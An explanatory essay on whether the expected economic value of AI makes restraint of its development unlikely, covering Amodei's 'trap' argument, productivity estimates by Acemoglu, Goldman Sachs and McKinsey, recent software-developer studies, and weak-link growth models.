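# Economic incentives for AI development and the willingness to restrain it

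## What does it mean to say that AI is too valuable to restrain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing, programming, translating or planning. The few companies that build the most capable systems, and their investors, expect to make a great deal of money from them. Many people inside and outside those companies think more capable AI could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping human control. One response is restraint, which means deliberately developing or deploying AI more slowly, or less far, than one could. Some people doubt there will be much restraint because they think AI is worth too much.

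### The trap

The clearest recent statement of this view is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei writes that AI stands to earn "literally trillions of dollars per year". He calls this a trap, arguing that AI is "such a glittering prize" that humanity will find it very hard to restrain the technology in any way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this the bleakest passage in the essay.

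In context, Amodei's claim is narrower than it sounds. He had just complained that American policymakers had largely rejected two fairly mild proposals, limits on the export of AI chips and "judicious regulation" of AI companies, neither of which would stop AI. He argues that the money to be made from AI makes even the simplest measures hard to adopt.

He also thinks that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", but there he leans mostly on other reasons. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in every democracy held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. Economic value comes into this argument alongside military value, but the argument would survive without it: a technology that won wars and earned nothing would be about as hard to halt.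 What he does think feasible is a "slight moderation", in which democracies deny their rivals chips and spend the resulting lead on building more carefully. (In September 2026 he went further and called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it.)

Quartz objected at the time that he is describing a gold rush he helps to lead. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to treat his claim with some care, since a company that believes restraint is nearly impossible has a ready excuse for not trying very hard.

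Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that physical constraints and economic incentives have more or less fixed which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and it ends with a job advertisement. They argue that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind, so bans "only delay the inevitable". Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this as total technological determinism and argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

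Mechanize's claim is more confident than Amodei's but narrower. Barnett and colleagues grant that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they think humanity cannot altogether give up one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Someone could accept this and still campaign for a ten-year pause. Two of the three had been more cautious earlier. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) thought regulation could hold back AI-driven growth, and said only that the lasting global coordination it would generally require "might be infeasible".

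### Two steps

The claim has two steps. First, people expect large gains from AI. Second, those expectations make them less willing to hold back.

The first step is about forecasts, and one can check how people arrive at them, but the second is about motives, which are much harder to establish. Somebody can expect trillions from AI and still ask for limits, as Amodei does. A company or a government can also press ahead for reasons that have little to do with money, because it doesn't believe in the danger, fears a rival, or thinks its own AI will be safer than anyone else's. To show that the money matters, one would want evidence that people who expect more from AI hold back less than others, or that the same people become less willing to hold back as the expected gains grow. High expectations could also have the opposite effect. An AI capable enough to transform the economy is presumably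 also capable enough to do enormous damage, so those who expect the most from it may have the most reason to be careful.

The second step requires only that people expect gains from AI, even if the gains never come. If investors are wrong about AI, their money still builds data centres, and governments still come to depend on the spending. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) think the AI boom is offsetting the damage from higher oil and gas prices. A government that slowed AI now would therefore risk some growth this year, regardless of what AI turns out to be worth in 2040.

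### Four levels of expectation

"Large gains" can mean very different things. Four levels of expectation are worth keeping apart:

1. A useful tool. AI does part of today's work faster or more cheaply. Output ends up somewhat higher than it would have been, and people still do most of the work.
2. Automation of most cognitive labour, which is paid work that consists of thinking, writing, calculating or deciding and that a person could in principle do through a computer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do nearly all such work at least as well as people. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" belongs here or higher. Somebody still has to lay the bricks.
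3. Explosive growth, meaning growth of world output about ten times faster than today, often put at 30% a year. (The 10–20% that Amodei thinks possible falls short of it.) Here machines replace people across most or all tasks, including physical ones.
4. An intelligence explosion that also confers power over rivals. AI systems build more capable successors, which then build theirs (recursive self-improvement), and each round comes faster than the last. The process might end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

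The third level depends on machines removing the limit that labour places on growth. Today an economy that earns more can buy more machines but not more people, so labour holds growth back. If machines can do what workers do, the income they generate can be spent on more machines, which raises output again. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models, finds that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result, but they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even, because land, energy, regulation or the pace of automation might prevent it.

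At the fourth level, the value of AI lies in getting ahead of rivals. Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to design the next, so that whoever leads may pull further ahead and become very hard to catch. Economists use the term "first-mover advantage" for the part of a gain that goes only to whoever gets there first. A state might pursue this advantage with no interest in economic growth, only because it fears a rival getting there. The fourth level therefore concerns power more than economic value, and arguments that AI is "too valuable" often mix the two.

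The levels may arrive out of order, and some may never arrive. Someone could expect AI to take over most office work but economic growth to stay ordinary, because a shortage of something else would limit it.

### A higher level or a higher growth rate

The first and third levels differ in kind as well as in size. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, AI raises this to 110, and growth then continues at its old pace. The economy is permanently 10% larger than it would have been without AI, but it grows no faster. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect raises the growth rate, so the percentage gap between the economy with AI and the one without it widens every year.

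The two can look alike in the early years. A 10% gain that takes ten years to arrive adds a little under one percentage point to annual growth for that decade and nothing afterward. A large enough level effect can temporarily look like explosive growth. If automation raised output tenfold over a decade, growth would average 26% a year before it fell back. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a burst among their three routes to explosive growth, which they define as world output in some year exceeding 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries from a crash.

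For scale, world output came to about $118 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Something that grows at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives the following:

| Annual growth | Years to double | World output after ten years, from $118 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | $144 trillion |
| 3.1% (the IMF's forecast for 2026) | 23 | $160 trillion |
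| 10% | 7.3 | $307 trillion |
| 30% | 2.6 | $1,630 trillion |

One per cent of world output is about $1.2 trillion, so the "trillions of dollars per year" in Amodei's passage amount to only a few per cent of what the world already produces. This comparison is rough, because a company's revenue is not the same as its contribution to output. If sums that large are enough to defeat mild regulation, the trap requires only the second level, or perhaps an optimistic version of the first, and not explosive growth or an intelligence explosion.

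The distinction also changes what a one-year delay costs. If AI brings a one-off gain of 10%, the world loses that 10% for a year, about $12 trillion at today's scale, and nothing afterwards. If AI lifts growth from 2% to 30%, output will be more than a fifth lower than without the delay for as long as the fast growth lasts, and the loss in dollars will keep growing. The delayed economy still reaches any given level of wealth only about eleven months late, so the loss is a less decisive argument against waiting than it sounds. People tend to choose which of these figures to quote according to whether they favor the delay.

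### Valuable to whom?

The private value of AI is what the decision-maker gets out of it, while its social value counts everyone's gains and losses. The two differ because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker.

AI development has both positive and negative externalities. If AI helps to find a cure, its social value may exceed its private value, because patients and their families may gain far more than the company can charge. Private value overstates social value if AI causes a disaster, since the company can lose at most everything it owns and other people bear the rest. Amodei thinks that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Much of what those workers lost would go to employers as savings or to customers as lower prices, so their loss would partly be a transfer within society. Trammell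 and Korinek find that fully automating production would also lower labour's share of output. Even with very fast growth, how much most people gained would therefore depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them.

"Too valuable to restrain" can therefore mean two things. The first is that AI is worth so much to everyone that restraint would be a mistake. Barnett and colleagues believe this in addition to believing in inevitability. They expect medical cures and vast abundance, and conclude that people should be glad. The second is that AI is worth so much to the people who decide that they will not restrain it, even where everyone would be better off if they did. Only the second is a trap, because if the first is right, a lack of restraint is good news and needs no remedy.

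Governments are supposed to correct for externalities, and within a country they sometimes do. But a government answers mainly to its own citizens and has little reason to count the harm its AI companies might do abroad, so externalities remain a problem between countries.

### Kinds of restraint, and who decides

Restraint covers a wide range of measures, and the price differs a lot from one to the next.

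| Kind of restraint | What it holds back | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Public use of a finished system, which its maker may still use internally | The company, or a government if the law requires approval first |
| Pausing training | The development of more capable AI, for a set time or until some condition holds | A company for itself, a government for its own industry, several governments together for the world |
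| Pacing | The speed at which capabilities grow | The same, though outsiders may struggle to tell a company that is pacing from one that is merely slow |
| A cap on capability | Any system above a stated level, with no end date | Governments, because one company's cap leaves its rivals free |
| A ban | A type of AI, or AI development altogether | A legislature at home, a treaty between states for the world |

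A company that delays a release by three months loses three months of sales and may keep its technical lead, while a worldwide ban would give up everything on the list of four levels. AI could easily be too valuable to ban worldwide but not too valuable to delay by three months, so we can learn rather little about one kind of restraint from evidence about another.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, classifies restraint by how many actors it requires. A single developer can "burn a lead", using its head start over competitors to slow down and work on safety, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. It can do either without anyone's permission. But the slowdown can last only as long as the lead, and dropping out does not remove the danger from other developers. Carlsmith would prefer ongoing checks that let developers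 advance to each new level once they have shown that it is safe enough, and he is wary of picturing restraint as one long pause after which the race resumes. Such checks would sacrifice less than a ban, since developers who met the standard could still gain most of the rewards.

Collective restraint requires several actors to slow down together. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about regulation within a country, though still fairly pessimistic. A state already has the authority to bind all of its companies at once, and it uses that authority to regulate aircraft and nuclear power. No one has that authority over countries, and he doubts that creating a body with such power over the whole world would be wise, even if it made AI safer.

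## How much would AI add if it automated only part of today's work?

If AI remains a tool that does part of today's work while people do the rest, economists can estimate the gain by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. The result is roughly the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress.

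### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved the underlying result in 1978. Applied to tasks, it comes to this:

rise in TFP ≈ (spending on the affected tasks ÷ GDP) × (average fall in their cost)

Suppose a country spends 1% of its GDP on programming and AI makes programming 30% cheaper. It can now get the same programs for 0.7% of GDP, and the freed workers and machines can produce something else worth 0.3% of GDP. TFP therefore rises by about 0.3%.

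Spending is the right weight because, in a competitive market, the price people pay for something reflects what a little more of it is worth to them. Even a very large improvement in a task adds almost nothing to output if people spend almost nothing on it. The theorem holds exactly only for tiny changes, but it is close enough for modest ones.

### Acemoglu's estimate

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) applied this theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in April 2024. His estimate for the United States takes four steps.

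1. Tasks that AI could do or help with make up 19.9% of the work in the economy. This comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks language models could speed up.
2. Within ten years, employers will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those tasks. The figure comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of computer vision systems with the wages of the people they would replace. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all tasks.
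3. On those tasks AI saves 27% of the labour cost, which is the average from two experiments. In one, professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time. In the other, customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. Labour is a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.
4. The gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% of TFP over ten years.

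The often-quoted "about 0.7%" comes from the first draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). That draft gave 0.71% because Acemoglu then put labour's share of the cost slightly higher. The annual gain is tiny, around 0.06% according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique that contrasts it with the immense effects many other forecasters expect.

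Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66% is too high. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no such measure, so AI has less to learn from and should save less. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to just over half a per cent.

The weakest input is probably the 23%. A computer vision system often needs cameras and special training for each site, whereas an office can subscribe to a language model right away. Employers may well find it worthwhile to automate far more than 23% of exposed office work. But even if they automated every exposed task, the gain would be only 2.9%, assuming the other inputs stayed the same.

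### The higher forecasts of 2023

A year earlier, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs had published a much larger estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023). They expected AI to raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years, and eventually to raise world output by 7%.

They also began with tasks, judging that AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in a US government database, up to a difficulty of 4 on a scale of 7. They excluded jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour. On these assumptions, a quarter of US work and 18% of work worldwide was exposed to automation. To estimate the effect on productivity, they drew partly on studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, which generally implied that productivity grew two or three percentage points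 a year faster.

Working backwards from Goldman's result shows how it differs from Acemoglu's. If annual growth in output per worker is just under 1.5 percentage points higher for ten years, output per worker ends up about 15% higher, so the same output needs about 13% less labour. If firms automate every task AI could do, they must be saving about half the labour on each one.

| | Acemoglu | Goldman Sachs, worked backwards |
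|---|---|---|
| US work exposed to AI | 20% | 25% |
| Share of that work which firms automate | 23% | 100% |
| Labour saved on each automated task | 27% | about 52% |
| Labour freed across the economy | 1.2% | 13% |

The two estimates use nearly the same figure for the share of tasks AI can do. The largest difference is in the share of those tasks that firms automate, which accounts for a factor of more than four, and the saving per task roughly doubles the gap again. Assuming that firms automate less and save more on each task would change how much these last two factors explain, but the share of tasks AI can do would still explain little.

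Much of the disagreement is about timing. Acemoglu's ten years start now, whereas Goldman's start only when at least half of the world's companies use AI, as The National's *AI may affect 300 million jobs but will boost global economy* (2023) reported. Goldman Sachs' later forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, put the boost to annual US growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034, and Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) gave the starting point as 0.1 points in 2027. If the boost rises evenly between those years, AI will have made the US economy about 2% larger by the end of 2034. Acemoglu's gain in TFP corresponds to roughly 1% more output over the same period, once firms invest in response to it, which is about half of Goldman's figure.

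In June 2023, the consultancy McKinsey instead estimated the value of 63 uses of generative AI and added them up. *The economic potential of generative AI* put the total at between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year. Four kinds of use accounted for 75% of the value, according to Gordon and Murray (2023) in *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy*. MediaPost's *McKinsey Analyzes Economic Impact Of Generative AI* reported that the total would roughly double if it included AI built into software that people use for other tasks.

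McKinsey's range equals 2.2% to 3.7% of world output in 2025, but it estimates what these uses could be worth, not what they will add in any particular year. If firms found only 23% of this potential worth pursuing within ten years, as Acemoglu assumed for exposed tasks, the range would fall to between 0.5% and 0.9% of world output, which includes his estimate of 0.66%. The agreement is partly luck, since the methods differ, but it again shows how much the estimated gains depend on adoption.

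If Acemoglu's figure held worldwide, the full gain would be worth about $780 billion a year. A one-year delay would cost the world that sum once, which is a weak reason to reject a delay. But even a tenth of that annual gain would be an enormous business for AI companies.

### What has happened to the saving per task

Nobody can check these forecasts against results yet, because Acemoglu's covers the decade to about 2034 and the first effect in Goldman's dated forecast is due next year. But researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on the forecasts' inputs, most of it from software, where AI has advanced furthest.

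Early estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers varied widely. Controlled experiments found that programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, while a 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers found that AI made them 19% slower. The tools have since improved a great deal, and more recent studies follow developers over months of ordinary work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double productivity within twelve months, as measured by pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

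Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate, from this comparison, is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more. They could not assign the tools at random, so the true size of the effect remains uncertain.

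A developer who produces 1.46 times as much needs about 32% less labour for each pull request, close to Acemoglu's 27%, but this saving doesn't account for the cost of the AI. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Other companies may not do as well. This one paid for AI without limits on use, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound. AI raised its output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could have been due to chance. A bank or tax office that runs on decades-old programs would probably see a gain closer to 12%.

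### Why the gains shrink on the way to final output

A pull request is not yet a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gains through later stages of development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-adopters were using AI privately. The table shows output after developers had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, as a multiple of what it would have been without these tools.

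| Stage | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to weak links. Software has to pass through several stages, and speeding up one stage helps only until the people at the next can't keep up. Suppose a release takes ten weeks: three and a half for programming and the rest for reviewing, testing and deciding. If AI makes programming 2.8 times as fast, the release still takes seven and three-quarter weeks, so a developer can put out about 29% more releases. Even if programming took no time at all, the increase would be only about 54%.

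In this example, no amount of code can replace a reviewer. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when the inputs must be used in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to substitute. Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. AI can therefore replace little of the human effort at the later stages, and even unlimited automation of the early stages would produce a finite gain.

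A company can loosen the constraint by letting AI do the checking as well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence that quality held up, but that measure would miss faults that take longer to appear. The company had set a target for output but none for reducing human review. Even without trillions of dollars at stake, this small restraint on AI gave way because it slowed people down.

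Which of the old forecasts looks right also depends on whether output is measured in commits or releases. With 2.8 times as many commits from the same labour, each commit takes 64% less labour, a larger saving than Goldman's forecast implies. With 1.3 times as many releases, each release takes 23% less, a little below Acemoglu's figure. Releases are the better guide to what AI adds to the economy, because customers buy released software rather than commits.

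Even the number of software releases may overstate AI's contribution. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in how much people used them during their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and it isn't clear from the data which explanation is right. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss some of the gains.

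### Adoption and profits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey, suggests that companies are writing more of their own software. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build one with AI.

The survey's findings on profits are less encouraging. About 89% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant, a share that also had not grown.

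AI may create value even when profits stay flat. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to cut prices too, so customers get the benefit. The survey also records what people believe about their organisations, which few of them will have measured. Its respondents are not typical, since 36% work for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Still, one would expect this pattern if most of the time that individuals save is lost before it affects their organisations' profits.

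Surveys that include small businesses find much lower AI use. The US Census Bureau, which asks firms of all sizes whether they use AI to produce goods or services, put the share at 3.7% in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024, shortly before Acemoglu's paper appeared. Use has risen since then, but whether Goldman's ten years have begun depends heavily on which firms one counts and on whether a firm qualifies as a user when an employee asks a chatbot for help with an email.

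### Where the method stops working

All of these calculations start from a list of today's tasks. A task that does not exist yet has no spending on it, so it gets a weight of zero. An economist who applied the method to computers in 1985 could have counted the savings on typing and bookkeeping but not the value of web search, which did not exist yet. Acemoglu accepts that AI could create new tasks but doubts they would add much within ten years. He also points out that some new tasks, such as online manipulation, would make people worse off.

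The fixed list of activities also limits how much the estimates can grow as AI improves. When Hatzius and colleagues assumed much more powerful AI, the exposed share of US work rose only from 25% to 27%, presumably because the list stayed the same. It reached 35% only when they assumed AI could also do physical work through robots.

The simple formula stops giving a usable answer when AI does nearly everything. Suppose AI took over 90% of all tasks and cut their cost by 90%. The formula multiplies the two and gives an 81% rise in productivity. But an economy that needs only 19% of its former resources to produce the same output could produce more than five times as much if it put the rest to equally good use. The remaining 10% of tasks might also become a bottleneck and hold output well below that.

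Acemoglu's calculation also has no term for gains that build on one another, such as income that buys more machines or AI that speeds up research, so it can yield only a level effect. He leaves out large scientific advances because he thinks they are unlikely to matter much within ten years. People who expect far more from AI mostly reject that judgement, along with his first two inputs. His 0.66% estimate assumes that firms will automate less than 5% of all tasks, so it is weak evidence against the view that AI will take over most cognitive labour.

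## What would it be worth to automate most intellectual work?

Acemoglu's estimate is small mainly because he expects firms to automate few tasks. If AI could instead do nearly all cognitive labour, a natural starting point for estimating its value would be what people now earn for that work.

### The wage bill

The world produces about $118 trillion a year. The International Labour Organization put the share going to workers, including the self-employed, at 52.4% in 2024. At that share, workers receive about $62 trillion a year.

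We can estimate the share of wages that pays for cognitive labour by using jobs that can be done from home as a proxy, since these are mostly jobs that people can do through a computer. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) uses US survey data on what each occupation involves, and concludes that 37% of American jobs can be done entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of wages.

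Applying the 46% share to the whole world gives $28 trillion. This is probably too high, because Dingel and Neiman also found that such jobs are a smaller share of the total in poorer countries. If the true share is 35%, which is only a guess, the figure is $22 trillion. The world therefore pays roughly $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year for cognitive labour, or between a sixth and a quarter of everything it produces.

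Anthropic has given investors a similar figure, about $30 trillion, for its "total addressable market". Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) points out that this is what a company could earn in a year if it captured 100% of its market, not a sales forecast. No company captures 100%, and few customers would replace people with AI that cost just as much.

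Amodei makes both corrections in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*. He puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied labour at 20% of the human price and had 25% of the market would earn 5% of that total, or $3 trillion. On the same assumptions, cognitive labour alone would bring in between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

Revenue could also exceed the wage bill, because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. If the price of legal advice fell by 80% and people bought ten times as much, they would spend twice as much on it as they do now. AI might also do work that nobody pays for today because no human could do it fast enough.

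The wage bill also doesn't measure what society would gain, because part of what employers save is income that workers lose. The world becomes richer only to the extent that displaced workers produce something else, or that cheap cognitive labour lets people do things they could not afford before.

### How the large claims were reached

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the value of AGI at about $13.5 quadrillion ($13,500 trillion) in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell (2022) explains the calculation in *If We Succeed*. He supposes that AGI raises everyone on Earth to the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, which would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Economists discount future income, counting each year's money for somewhat less than the previous year's. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent income is worth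 twenty times its annual amount, so the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion.

The $13.5 quadrillion is the value of reaching the goal, and Russell does not predict that we will reach it. The figure assumes that the gain arrives all at once. If it arrived gradually over twenty years, the figure would fall to $6.8 quadrillion. Doubling the discount rate to 10% would have about the same effect. Russell assumes no revolutionary inventions beyond AGI itself, but he does assume robots that can build houses and perform surgery, so a good part of the sum comes from automating physical work.

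Russell concludes that the incentives to develop AI are huge and that the momentum "appears unstoppable". He still signed the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. At least in his case, an enormous estimate of AI's economic value has not reduced his willingness to restrain its development.

Amodei's figure of 10–20% annual growth has less calculation behind it. It goes back to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described 20% annual growth as a "dream scenario" for developing countries. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped to develop. Poor countries can grow quickly by copying what rich ones already do, so a hope for them is weak evidence about the United States. However, his January 2026 essay gives 10–20% as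 a possible growth rate without limiting it to poor countries.

This is moderate by the standards of people who work on AI. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth* mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The same brief summarises an article that calls even double-digit growth extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

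Amodei's two figures are a little hard to reconcile. Ten years of 10% growth would add $189 trillion to annual world output, and $3 trillion of revenue is less than 2% of that. Either he expects the revenue at an earlier date, or he expects nearly all of the gain to go to others rather than AI companies.

When Barnett and colleagues launched Mechanize in April 2025, they described its potential market as the total wages of American workers, $18 trillion a year, or about $60 trillion worldwide. These figures include manual work. They accept that AI will help workers for a while, but they expect AI that fully replaces workers to be more competitive in the long run. A firm that gives its accountant a tool that doubles their speed still has to pay the accountant, but with an AI accountant it would save the salary and could run a thousand copies in the week before a tax deadline.

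That account explains well why firms would want full automation, but not how much richer the world would become, which depends on the work AI hasn't yet taken over.

### Weak links

Suppose that half of all spending goes on intellectual work and half on manual work, that every product needs both in fixed proportions, and that AI makes the intellectual work free. If everyone who did intellectual work moves to manual work, and is as good at it as the people already doing it, the world can do twice as much manual work and so make twice as many products. Output cannot more than double, however capable the AI becomes. The gain will be smaller if the people who move are worse at manual work, and there will be no gain if nobody moves.

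The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study such weak links across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, allow for some substitution between tasks and derive this formula:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of spending that goes on the tasks that become free, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a *σ* of 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. They put cognitive labour at a third of US GDP. If AI made all of it free, output would rise by just under a fifth. Making only software free, at 2% of GDP, would raise output by less than 1%.

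These gains are so small partly because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of other work fixed, so the people whom AI replaces do nothing else. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and were worth as much there as in their old jobs, the exponent in the formula would become 1 ÷ (1 − *σ*). That makes a large difference when a third of spending goes on tasks that become free:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if displaced workers do nothing else | Rise in output if they all move to the remaining tasks at full value |
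|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The middle column presumably better describes the first few years, and the right-hand column the period after people have retrained. Neither column includes the extra machines that a richer economy would buy. At an elasticity of one, the gain would be infinite, which is a good reason to think the true elasticity is lower.

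A few tasks that haven't been automated can hold back even a very advanced economy. With *σ* at 0.3, making 95% of the economy's work free would raise output only 3.6 times if no workers moved into the remaining 5%. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at that remaining work, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is about 0.5% a year.

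They also simulate how automation might spread. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, the bottom of Amodei's range. Growth then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

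I would not lean on those dates.

The simulations depend on a history of which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti got that history by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people do would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the large gains from AI will come only after it has taken over the vast majority of weak links, while the dangers may come early, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that was superb at programming but mediocre at everything else would add little to output, but somebody could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab. If Jones is right, slowing AI development in the early years would reduce growth only slightly and might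 avoid a good deal of danger.

### Loosening the limit

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly AI-like. New ideas in the model improve all tasks according to one general formula, whereas real inventors would work on the bottlenecks, because that is where the money would be. The model also has no digital workers, which a country could invest in to relieve the shortage of labour directly. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

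Robots would raise the limit further. Amodei expects AI to speed up the development of robots and then to control them, so he doubts that manual work will protect people for long. If robots also made half of the manual work in the earlier example free, a quarter of the original spending would go on work that still needed people, and output could at most quadruple. Each further halving of that share would double the maximum again. Real robots need metal and electricity, so they would never be quite free. Customers can also raise the limit, for instance by accepting a video call with an AI instead of a visit to the doctor.

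Some people therefore expect very fast growth while humans still have jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu, quoted in the newsletter *Faster, Please*, think that even the temporary burst of explosive growth they describe would not require full automation. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* treats their paper as a useful thought experiment with a limited method. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist and disagree mostly about how long each will last.

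The research organisation RAND simulated two kinds of future, one in which AI only assists people and one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was 2.6 percentage points higher in the second at the median, and 3.8 points higher on average. An extra 2.6 points a year for ten years would leave output roughly 29% higher, between the two figures in the table for an elasticity of 0.3. RAND regards its results as an upper bound, because it assumed that the AI is safe and does what people want.

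### Wages and output

Weak links limit the gains from AI but benefit the people who do the remaining work. In the example where thinking is free, all income goes to whoever supplies the manual half. Whether workers keep sharing in the gains depends on whether some of that work always remains.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how automation affects wages. In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, which crowds people into the tasks that remain and pushes their wages down. Investment in machines also makes each remaining worker more productive, which pushes wages up. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or investment proceeds faster.

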